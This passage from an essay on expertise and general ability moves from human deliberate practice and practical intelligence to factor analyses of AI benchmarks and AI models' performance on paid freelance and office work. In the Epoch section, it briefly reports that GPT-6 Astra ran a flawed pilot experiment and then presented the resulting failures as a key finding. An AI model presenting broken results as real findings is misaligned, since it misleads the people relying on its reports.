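The psychologist Anders Ericsson thought this kind of substitution was the rule. In 1993 he and two colleagues proposed that differences in skill mostly reflect deliberate practice, long work on exercises designed to correct particular weaknesses, with feedback on the results. A violinist practises deliberately by repeating one difficult bar until it is clean, rather than playing through favourite pieces. Ericsson later argued that experts build mental mechanisms that let them bypass the limits of their general ability, and in 2007 he and two co-authors wrote that IQ has no correlation with expert performance in chess, music, sport or medicine.

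Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2015), in *Rethinking Expertise*, describe a broad consensus that expertise requires a long period of practice. Researchers disagree about how much else matters. When Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined the available studies in 2014, deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sport, but only 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions. Ericsson objected that they had counted activities, such as group training and ordinary play, that did not meet his definition of deliberate practice.

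His objection has some force, and the percentages may be too low for another reason. Most studies ask people to remember how much they practised over many years. If those memories have a reliability of, say, 0.60, the figure for games rises from 26% to 43%. But practice would still leave more than half of the variance unexplained.

Surgeons still need training, despite the tiny figure for the professions. As with the student pilots, practice that everyone has done can't explain the differences between them.

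Even on the uncorrected figures, practice predicts performance in chess and similar games much better than ability does. Practice accounts for 26% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.22 for mental tests in chess. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study of pianists playing from sheet music they had not seen before, in which practice accounted for 45% of the variance. Working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, accounted for another 7.4%, and it helped well-practised pianists about as much as less-practised ones. Practice may not completely replace ability in sight-reading because the music is always new to the player.

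Chess players who start young reach higher ratings than late starters, even after allowing for the amount of training. In one sample, 24% of those who began by the age of 12 became international-level players, compared with 2% of those who began later. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that accumulated hours of training explain nearly all differences in skill, although children who start early may also be keener or have parents who play.

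### Is practical intelligence a separate ability?

Robert Sternberg and Richard Wagner offered another explanation of why clever people can be bad at practical work. They argued that ordinary intelligence tests measure academic intelligence, which is largely distinct from practical intelligence. *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002) contrasts the problems that each handles. An exam question is already defined, supplies all the necessary information and has one correct answer, whereas a problem at work is often vague, lacks some of the facts and has several possible solutions, each with drawbacks.

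Sternberg's group measures practical intelligence by testing tacit knowledge. One US Army company commander, for example, had learned to handle routine problems himself and to go to his interfering superior only with serious ones. A fellow commander who constantly went to the superior lost his command after 12 months. The researchers use incidents like this to write descriptions of awkward work situations, each with a list of possible responses. Test-takers rate how good each response is, and usually score well if their ratings match those of experts.

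People in more senior positions tend to score higher on these tests. Years of experience predict scores less consistently. Salespeople and managers with more experience did better in some studies, but in two others, one of managers and one of military leaders, people who had spent longer in a job or organisation did worse. Hedlund and colleagues suggest that people who learn well get promoted and move on. Junior people may also sometimes be right when they disagree with the experts, in which case the tests partly measure agreement with those in charge.

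The claim that practical intelligence is distinct rests largely on the finding that scores on these tests usually correlate only trivially with general ability. *RIOT IQ's Is practical intelligence a real ability separate from general intelligence*, from a company that sells intelligence tests, points out that Wagner and Sternberg's early research used students at an elite university, who differ little in ability. If the true correlation were 0.40 and these students' ability scores were spread only 0.6 times as widely as everyone else's, the correlation among them would be about 0.25, which a study of 50 students couldn't reliably tell apart from zero. Sternberg distrusted statistical corrections for this narrower spread. Brody (2003) replied that the assumptions behind a correction may be wrong, but the uncorrected correlation is distorted too.

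Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, attacked the larger claim that practical intelligence is a general factor that predicts success at least as well as general ability. She argued that Sternberg's group had reported results selectively and ignored contrary evidence. Their few studies of tacit knowledge were mostly poorly documented and covered only five occupations, and in her view no result from them could have shown that practical intelligence predicts success as well as general ability does.

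Sternberg's reply in the same issue defended his whole research programme, of which tacit knowledge was one part, and Gottfredson answered him. The two sides were closer on the value of ordinary tests than this exchange suggests. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, Grigorenko, Sternberg and their colleagues accept that ordinary tests predict performance in many situations, and they would not replace them with tests of practical intelligence.

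Gottfredson has the stronger argument about a general factor. To show that one exists, researchers would have to find that people who pick up the unwritten rules of one job also pick up those of quite different jobs, beyond what their general ability would predict. A test of how to manage soldiers can't show this by itself. It may still be a good measure of job knowledge that no manual contains, and such knowledge fits easily into Schmidt and colleagues' account.

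### Biases that intelligence does little to prevent

Reasoning also has parts that intelligence tests hardly measure. Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported in 2008 that American students with high scores on college admissions tests were about as prone as others to many well-known biases, such as continuing with a bad investment because of money already spent, letting an irrelevant number pull their estimates towards it, and judging evidence more favourably when it supported their own side. Higher scorers did better on some other problems, such as recognising that an argument is invalid even when its conclusion is true.

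Stanovich and West's explanation is that a person must first notice that an intuitive answer needs checking. Someone who keeps paying to repair an old car may be able to work out that the money already spent is gone whatever he does, but the garage bill doesn't prompt him to. An exam question makes it clear that there is something to work out. Range restriction is a possible objection here too, since university students vary less in ability than the public. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because similar students' scores did predict their performance on other reasoning problems.

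### Ability without experience, and experience without ability

Few studies compare people who have relevant experience with people who have none. One of them tested how well 86 pilots and 96 non-pilots understood and remembered instructions from air traffic control. General mental abilities accounted for 29% of the variance in scores, and aviation knowledge and flying hours for a further 37%. Non-pilots with good memories could do fairly well because everyone has practised following spoken instructions. The difference between the two groups would surely have been much larger if the task had been to land the aircraft.

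The best evidence on people who have completed training comes from the US military. Hambrick and colleagues analyzed hands-on tests of 10,088 service members in 31 jobs. Scores on the entrance test correlated with performance at 0.34 in the first year and at about 0.2 in each later period. The researchers also fitted an equation that predicts performance from both test scores and experience, where performance has a standard deviation of 10 points. Each percentile point on the entrance test added 0.096 points, and each tenfold increase in experience added about 8.1 points. (The equation uses logarithms, and only base 10 fits the range of service lengths in the data.) Doubling someone's experience therefore added about 2.4 points, as much as 25 percentile points on the entrance test.

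On these figures, a recruit of average ability with two years in a job should do about as well as one at the 75th percentile with one year. Experience makes up for very large differences in ability less easily. In an earlier analysis of the same project, the lowest-scoring group never reached the level at which the highest-scoring group had started, even after more than three years. But the highest-scoring group had already been through military training by that starting point, so the comparison doesn't show that ability alone outweighs experience. On its own, ability accounted for only 4.4% of the differences in performance, and experience for only 2.8%, before any correction for measurement error.

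Low or average ability seems to hold people back least where the rules stay fixed and results come quickly, as in Go and at the racetrack. But the skill people acquire there may be very narrow. In *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn found that such knowledge did not carry over to unfamiliar situations until someone pointed out the similarities.

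## Do AI models have a general ability?

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 language models' scores on 10 benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

The benchmarks covered science questions, competition mathematics, programming, long documents and following instructions. Two of them tested agents, one on customer service (τ-Bench) and one on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench). The researchers compared the data with random tables of the same size to decide how many factors to keep, and found only one factor larger than chance would produce.

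A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The 75% figure is the average of the ten squared loadings. The two agent benchmarks had loadings of 0.82 and 0.83, so the factor accounts for roughly two thirds of the differences between models on each of them. The loadings imply an average correlation between benchmarks of about 0.75 when multiplied in pairs, as in the earlier three-test example. Human mental tests more often correlate at 0.4 or 0.5.

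*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes studies of older models that found much the same. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 34 tasks and found that scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. They identified three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), although these fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. Ilić and Gignac, whose general factor of 66% was mentioned earlier, cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to remove near-duplicates. They tried to sort the benchmarks into categories from a theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. A general factor plus one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge did fit. So the general factor looks like the human one, but the narrower abilities beneath it may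 differ from human ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks of different categories. This gap is small. To claim that models have a distinct mathematical ability, for example, we would want mathematics benchmarks to correlate clearly more strongly with one another than with history tests. Still, by the formula used earlier for job performance, a correlation of 0.68 means that a model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a benchmark from a different category only about three times in four.

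### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score based on dozens of benchmarks. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. It also needs a slope s, which is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is then:

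expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose every slope is 1, and on an easy benchmark model A scores 27% and model B scores 73%. By the formula, A is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and B is one unit above it, so B is two units ahead of A. On a harder benchmark that A never took, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is two units ahead of B. C is therefore four units ahead of A, although they share no benchmark, and we can predict that C would score 95% on the easy one. With real data, the program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores.

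*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the technical paper behind the index, presents the index's method as the simplest statistical framework possible. The index can't show that models have a general ability, because its formula assumes one capability per model. The formula would rank models even if the benchmarks had little in common, though it would then predict individual scores badly. The units are also partly a product of the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, compares them to IQ points, in that ten points at the bottom of the scale need not be the same amount of ability as ten points at the top. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists trials on professional work, such as the Remote Labor Index, among the inputs, so some of the agreement between the index and those trials is built in.

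In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also examined what remains once the common dimension is removed. It names the second dimension after Claude, Anthropic's family of models. One reader's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* loosely describe this dimension as how good a model is at code while being bad at everything else. If a dimension tracks the developer that closely, it probably reflects training choices more than how abilities must fit together.

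### Is the common factor just model size?

Language models differ enormously in how many parameters (adjustable numbers) they contain, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size.

Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 openly available models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Scores on any two tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

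Kearns then changed the model to let size influence the factors directly, and replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and scores with an S-shaped curve. Instead of one dominant factor, the new model had three sizeable ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. One covered simple counting and parsing, another sarcasm and common sense, and the smallest tasks with many steps to keep track of. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been illusory.

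The results don't support such a strong conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it produced almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, rather than the allowance for size, therefore seems to have split the factor. Three factors also don't rule out a general one, because they can correlate with one another, as the group factors in people's test scores do.

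In a simpler and more informative analysis in the same thesis, Kearns removed the effect of model size from the scores on each task and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, as expected if size accounted for about 31% of the differences on a typical task, since (0.64 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.48. The largest component shrank from about 62% of the total variance to 49%, which is still within the usual range for people.

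Size was also a poor guide to performance on new tasks. Kearns withheld one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the top fifth of scores on the withheld task. The average squared error was 3.56 with size alone, 1.47 with ordinary principal components, and 1.16 with the new method, though the difference between the last two could easily be chance. Both of the better methods used five dimensions, so the result doesn't isolate a single general factor, but it does show that scores on other tasks contain a good deal of information that size does not.

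Some of that information may concern training data. Two models of equal size can have learned from text that differs greatly in amount and quality, and Kearns's measure of size ignores this. The number of models also makes the study's evidence look stronger than it is, because the 4,395 models share 64 basic designs and many are presumably adaptations of the same few originals.

Even if size and data together explained the whole factor, it could still be a real ability, because size and data might produce that ability. Regular training makes people better at both running and swimming, partly by strengthening the heart, which both rely on. More parameters might similarly improve some mechanism that a model uses for every task, or they might just give it room for more separate tricks, some for algebra and others for sarcasm. Correlations between scores look the same in either case. Researchers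 could learn more by disabling parts of a model and checking which scores fall. If the same parts matter for algebra, sarcasm and object tracking, the case for a common mechanism becomes much stronger.

### Release dates

In a primary school, shoe size and vocabulary correlate because older children have more of both. Spearman corrected his schoolboys' ranks for age to avoid this problem. Factor analyses of AI models often include models from several years, and Epoch AI notes that models separated by years differ on almost any task. Including them together raises the correlations between tests, especially where few models have taken both. Epoch's examples are FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, and METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model can complete. The overall correlation between these two is high, but current models differ on them.

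Pooling models from different generations can greatly raise the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose that among models of the same generation, each benchmark has a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5, as in a typical set of human tests. If we pool several generations, and general progress adds another unit of variance, the same for every benchmark, the correlation rises to (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.75, the average that Haznitrama and colleagues' loadings imply. Their 75% may not have arisen this way, but it could have, so we can't compare it with the 40–60% found in people and conclude that ability is more general in machines.

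Researchers could repeat the analysis on models released within a few months of one another. If the factor mostly reflected progress over time, it would disappear; otherwise, it would need another explanation. The sample would be small, though, and companies tend to publish only the models that did well in their own tests.

### Benchmarks that resemble one another

Benchmark designers like tasks that a computer can grade, so most benchmarks consist of written problems with definite answers. They also avoid tasks that every model passes or every model fails, because those tasks can't be used to rank models. BIG-Bench Hard includes only tasks on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater, and the leaderboard that Kearns used presented all of them as multiple-choice questions. A model that is good at written multiple-choice questions will have an advantage on all 19 tasks, whatever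 else they have in common.

Results on less familiar tests are different. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 a set of Raven's matrices, a standard psychological test of fluid reasoning in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. On the picture version, people average 81%, while GPT-5 got about 28% and the best of the ten, Qwen3-VL, got about 49%. The models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about -0.6 to 0.7. But such a low correlation would be odd in people, whose scores on these puzzles track general ability well.

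The same researchers adapted a memory test in which tokens are hidden in boxes and the player must avoid reopening boxes known to be empty. Models and people could both consult a full record of earlier moves. On the harder picture version, people scored 0.96 out of 1, but six of the ten models scored below 0.03. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with the picture alone and 0.99 when a text description accompanied it, so its main difficulty was probably reading the picture rather than working out where to look. Almost anyone who can reason through this game can also see the boxes, but an AI model can be good at the reasoning and poor at reading the picture, and a factor extracted from written tests won't show that gap.

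Similarity between benchmarks can't fully explain why scores correlate, because Epoch found a correlation of 0.68 even between categories. A better test would include tasks unlike the usual ones, such as picture puzzles, long conversations and work with unfamiliar software, and measure how much of the variance in scores a single factor still explains.

### Developers who train for everything at once

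Differences in AI companies' budgets could produce a common factor in their models' scores, even if training in one skill doesn't improve any other. A company with a large budget can buy mathematics problems, hire programmers to write coding exercises, and pay specialists to grade answers about law. Its models will then beat a poorer rival's in all three subjects. Similarly, rich schools may get better results than poor ones in both chemistry and music because they can afford good laboratories and good music teachers, even if chemistry lessons don't improve students' music.

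Testing this requires experiments. To measure transfer, researchers could train copies of one model on a single field and test how their performance changes in others. They could also write new tests of kinds that no developer has prepared for. If the factor mainly reflects preparation, it should predict scores on these tests much less well than scores on familiar ones. Kearns's withheld tasks don't settle this, because BIG-Bench Hard was public and developers could have prepared for all of it.

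I think the general factor is a real regularity in how models differ, though differences in release date and size make it look stronger than it is. It is still unclear whether a common mechanism produces it. The answer may not matter much for choosing between two models, since a correlation can be useful whatever its cause, but it matters a great deal for predicting how a model will do on work that nobody trained it for.

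### Do intelligence benchmarks predict usefulness?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that tests of machine intelligence poorly predict what users care about, and that researchers should stop treating intelligence as the thing to measure. Their main example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that involve inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. They compare models' scores on its first two versions with LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They also show scores on three practical tests: OpenBookQA (science questions), Entity Extraction (picking out items such as names from text) and StackUnseen (programming questions). They report that models with higher ARC-AGI scores are not necessarily better on LMArena, and don't reliably score higher on the practical tests.

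This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The paper's text doesn't give a correlation coefficient, list the models or give their number. A higher-scoring model is "not necessarily" better at any correlation below 1. LMArena votes are a doubtful measure of usefulness, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. A multiple-choice science test is hardly closer to real work than a puzzle is.

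ARC-AGI may well be a special case. In Haznitrama and colleagues' data, the picture version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with standard benchmarks but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2. Only six models had scores on both tests, and five scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2. Without the sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation drops to about 0.65. Still, both tests plausibly depend on a fairly narrow skill with visual patterns. If so, Dhar and colleagues have shown at most that this skill predicts other things badly, not that the general factor does.

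Their conceptual argument is better. They separate three assumptions that people often treat as one: that a system should perform well across many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks can represent its ability (stability), and that a single inner capacity produces its successes (realism). Someone can accept generality and reject the other two. For example, an engineer can build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without supposing that it has a single quantity called athletic intelligence. If the sampling account is right, performance on different tasks can also correlate without a single underlying capacity, and that account is as hard to rule out for machines as for people.

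Dhar and colleagues would instead measure how success declines as tasks get harder. If h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the success rate at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success, they define a spread S by:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

One measure of generality is 1/S, where S is the spread in difficulty of the tasks a model passes. A model that passes all the easy tasks and fails all the harder ones should therefore count as more general than one with scattered successes. But a model can also score lower because it can do more. If a model passes every task up to difficulty H and fails everything harder, the mean difficulty of the tasks it passes, h̄, is H/2, and S² is H³/12. A second model with twice the limit has an S 2.8 times as large, and so only about 35% of the first model's generality, even though it can do everything the first can and more. The measure makes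 sense only for comparing models with similar limits.

They also offer a theorem in favour of testing on many tasks. According to the theorem, with n tasks of m questions each, the error in estimating a model's average performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). But their own derivation includes a separate error term that depends only on the number of tasks, so asking more questions per task cannot reduce it. For example, you can't find out whether a model can plan a delivery route by asking it a million questions about tax law. If anything, this correction strengthens the practical advice that a varied set of tasks is more useful than a long list of similar ones for predicting performance on new work.

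The loadings of 0.82 and 0.83 for customer service and command-line work are better evidence about usefulness than the charts of ARC-AGI and LMArena. They come from 156 models and suggest that general ability predicts performance on agent benchmarks quite well when the models differ widely. The prediction would be weaker for two leading models released in the same month. The customer service and command-line benchmarks also have fixed rules and automatic grading, unlike most work for customers and employers.

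## How well do AI models do whole pieces of paid work?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is the most direct test of whether AI models can produce the finished work that clients pay for. It consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best of six agents produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for that model. Models have clearly improved, but the test conditions changed between the two results, and the projects cover only some kinds of work.

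### Which projects are in the index

Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the work, and the product that a professional delivered. One client wanted five short animations and a 3D model to advertise a pair of earbuds, and supplied only pictures of the earbuds. Another wanted a web game, small enough to load quickly on a phone, in which players merge falling objects. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few large jobs raise these averages. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

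The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, built the index. They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and advertised in the categories that suited a standard test. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and bought examples of their past work for about $41 each. They removed projects with missing files, incomplete briefs or private information, which cut the first 550 to about 200, and then added a few dozen from elsewhere. They published ten of the final 240 and kept the rest private so that developers could not train models on them.

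The scores depend heavily on what the researchers left out. They excluded physical work, work that needs a team, and work that involves dealing with clients, such as tutoring or customer service. They also excluded jobs whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results, and products that a web browser can't display, such as desktop software. They left out most legal work because the documents contain personal information. They also dropped content writing and related categories on the grounds that AI models could already do many of the projects.

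Only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories remain, with a strong lean towards video, 3D modelling, graphic design and audio. Leaving out writing lowers the scores relative to freelance work as a whole, while leaving out work with teams and clients probably raises them. Nobody has measured how far these two biases cancel out, so a score of 41.3% does not mean AI can do 41.3% of remote work.

### How people judge the work

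An evaluator reads the brief, studies the professional's work and then the AI's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. Normally three evaluators judge each project independently and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. People still do the judging because AI judges overrate the newest models.

Evaluations in the first round took 11 minutes on average, for projects that took days. Much of the work had glaring errors, and evaluators could stop at the first fatal one. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly all the work failed. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time.

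The audits are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked all the work that evaluators had accepted. Two of the researchers also judged 50 random projects and found no good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. But with only 50 checks, the rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the top score at the time. The evaluators also knew which work came from an AI, and their training covered typical AI mistakes, so some may have been stricter with that work than a client would be.

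A human wouldn't necessarily score 100% either. The standard is one freelancer's finished product, which in most cases a client had paid for. A second freelancer with the same brief would presumably sometimes do worse, but the researchers did not report how often, so there is no human score to compare with the models'. Epoch AI reviews other organisations' benchmarks and grades them as verified or flawed where it can, but its review, *Remote Labor Index*, gives this one neither grade, for lack of information.

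### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In the first round, the commercial agent Manus passed six projects, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed five each, and GPT-5 passed four. The agents did well at tasks such as making sound effects for a retro video game and designing Halloween advertisements. Some of their failures were crude, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the set's total cost of $143,991.

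The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models in mid-2026, and Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists other models. The table shows how the scores rose. Its last column converts each rate into a number of projects out of 240, and every rate matches a whole number.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed |
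|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5's score was first published as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to the model when evaluators had results for only 218 projects. If it had failed all the others, it would have scored 14.6%. Newer models did not always do better than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro came out after all six of the original agents but passed only three projects, three fewer than Manus, though that difference could easily be chance.

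Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. In the first round, the computer-use scaffold stopped agents after an hour by default, no agent could spend more than $30 on a project, and the average attempt cost $2.34. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) suspect that this round understated what the models could do. The machines lacked much of the software that the projects needed, and one scaffold strongly encouraged models to make videos with a separate generator that rendered text badly.

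By mid-2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor if the task needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which cost more for the same amount of text. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would, and sent it back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

But better conditions can't explain all of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software than the first agents, yet passed only nine projects. In the mid-2026 round, all three models worked under similar conditions, and Fable 5 passed 38 projects to Opus 4.8's 20. Most of that gap is probably due to the model, although the larger budget may have helped.

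A client pays for an agent's failures as well as its successes, so an agent that passes more projects isn't necessarily cheaper than a freelancer. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 it was allowed on every project, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. It presumably spent less, since the Center for AI Safety chose a limit that most projects would not reach. A client would still have to inspect every product to find the one in six worth keeping.

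It is unclear who ran the November evaluation, because Anthropic did not name the evaluators alongside the scores. Three of the four models it compared are its own. Scale Labs normally runs the human evaluations for the index, and Anthropic presumably needed the cooperation of the benchmark's makers because 230 of the projects are private. The table lists no time limit, budget or scaffold for the index, only "high effort" for Fable 5.2.

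The same table gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the previous model in the series. If both models worked under the same conditions, the number of projects passed rose from 43 to 99. Sampling error for a score near 41% on 240 projects is about six percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the increase. It might come from training on similar work or from greater general ability, and the scores alone don't show which.

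### Exam scores and paid work in four models

Anthropic's table also allows a rough comparison between academic ability and performance on paid work. It has scores for four models on both the Remote Labor Index and Humanity's Last Exam, the set of very hard academic questions mentioned earlier. The models could use tools on the exam.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | Remote Labor Index | Projects passed |
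|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% | 50 |

The two rankings are nearly the same. Spearman, whose schoolboys began this subject, also gave his name to a correlation between ranks. For n models, if d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is:

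ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Fable 5.2 ranks first and Opus 5.5 second on both the exam and the paid projects, while Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra swap third and fourth place. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. But GPT-6 Astra passed seven more projects than Fable 5.1 despite scoring 8 points lower on the exam.

Four models are too few to show much either way. Four items can come in 24 orders, and 4 of those agree with a given ranking at least this well, so chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. The correlation would also have fallen to 0.4 if GPT-6 Astra had passed two more projects and so overtaken Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 could easily be luck as well. Almost all of the apparent relationship comes from Fable 5.2. The other three models differ by more than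 ten points on the exam and by less than four on the index, in no consistent order.

The table gives mixed evidence on whether GPT-6 Astra is better at practical work than its exam score suggests. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office projects, it comes last of the four models, with 52.0% against 61.5% for Fable 5.1. The exam is also an imperfect measure of general ability, since it had the weakest link to the general factor in Haznitrama and colleagues' data. A proper test of whether general ability predicts performance on paid work would need dozens of models working under the same conditions.

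### When most of the work is right

AA-Briefcase is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its 91 tasks come from projects lasting several weeks, and the information a model needs is scattered through thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported in June 2026 that Fable 5, the best model at the time, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

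Five months later Anthropic reported 66.1% for Fable 5.2. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 3% success rate, because it comes from version 1.1 of the benchmark and is a rubric score, which gives credit for individual requirements. A model can meet two thirds of the requirements on average without completing any task.

A model can score well on a rubric and still complete few tasks, because completing a task means meeting every requirement. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten in about one attempt out of 74. Even if it meets each requirement 95% of the time, it will complete only about 60% of tasks. Real requirements aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a task fails several of them together, so complete successes are probably more common than in this example. Even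 so, a rubric score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do anywhere near 65% of the work.

Epoch AI found the same gap when it tested models on its own employees' work. The testing began in February 2026, when Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to automate his job and the AI failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes one attempt, in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data Ho had given it. The article looked passable at first, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. He gave AI a 5% chance of succeeding at this task by the end of 2026, and expected the chance to reach 50% around late 2028 or early 2029.

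In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) judged the results by the standards that apply to employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and her co-authors count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it.

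The 65% may also exaggerate how close the models are, since they may have met mostly the easier requirements. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer could credit the report's structure and statistics even though its main conclusion was worthless. Despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 crammed so much into a chart that readers would struggle to get the point, whereas a human designer produced something clean and simple.

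Drafts that fail this way save time only if checking and correcting them is faster than doing the work from scratch. That is hard to achieve when a mistake looks like a real result, as it did in the pilot experiment.

Fable 5.1 could usually make a basic chart well enough on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Leaving out work that models can do, as the Remote Labor Index did with content writing, lowers their scores, so models that score low on such a test may still be able to do a good deal of useful work outside it.

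Epoch later repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees, even though two of them had the highest scores of any model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure of general capability described in the last section. This is better evidence that high general ability doesn't guarantee practical competence than the four-model comparison, because Hong compared the most capable models with an actual workplace standard. But the study covers only one organisation, whose staff do unusually research-heavy work and wrote the requirements themselves.

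### Why other benchmarks give such different scores

In February 2026 the best model passed 4% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, 30% of the tasks on another work benchmark and 74% on OpenAI's GDPval, according to a comparison by Brand and Burnham. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or answering a question about a pension plan. Experts compare each result with a professional's. The 74% combines the 60% of comparisons that GPT-5.2 Pro won with the 14% it tied.

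The 30% is Claude Opus 4.6's score on APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor. Its 480 tasks imitate the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Professionals need about two hours for each task, compared with seven for a GDPval task and 29 for one from the Remote Labor Index.

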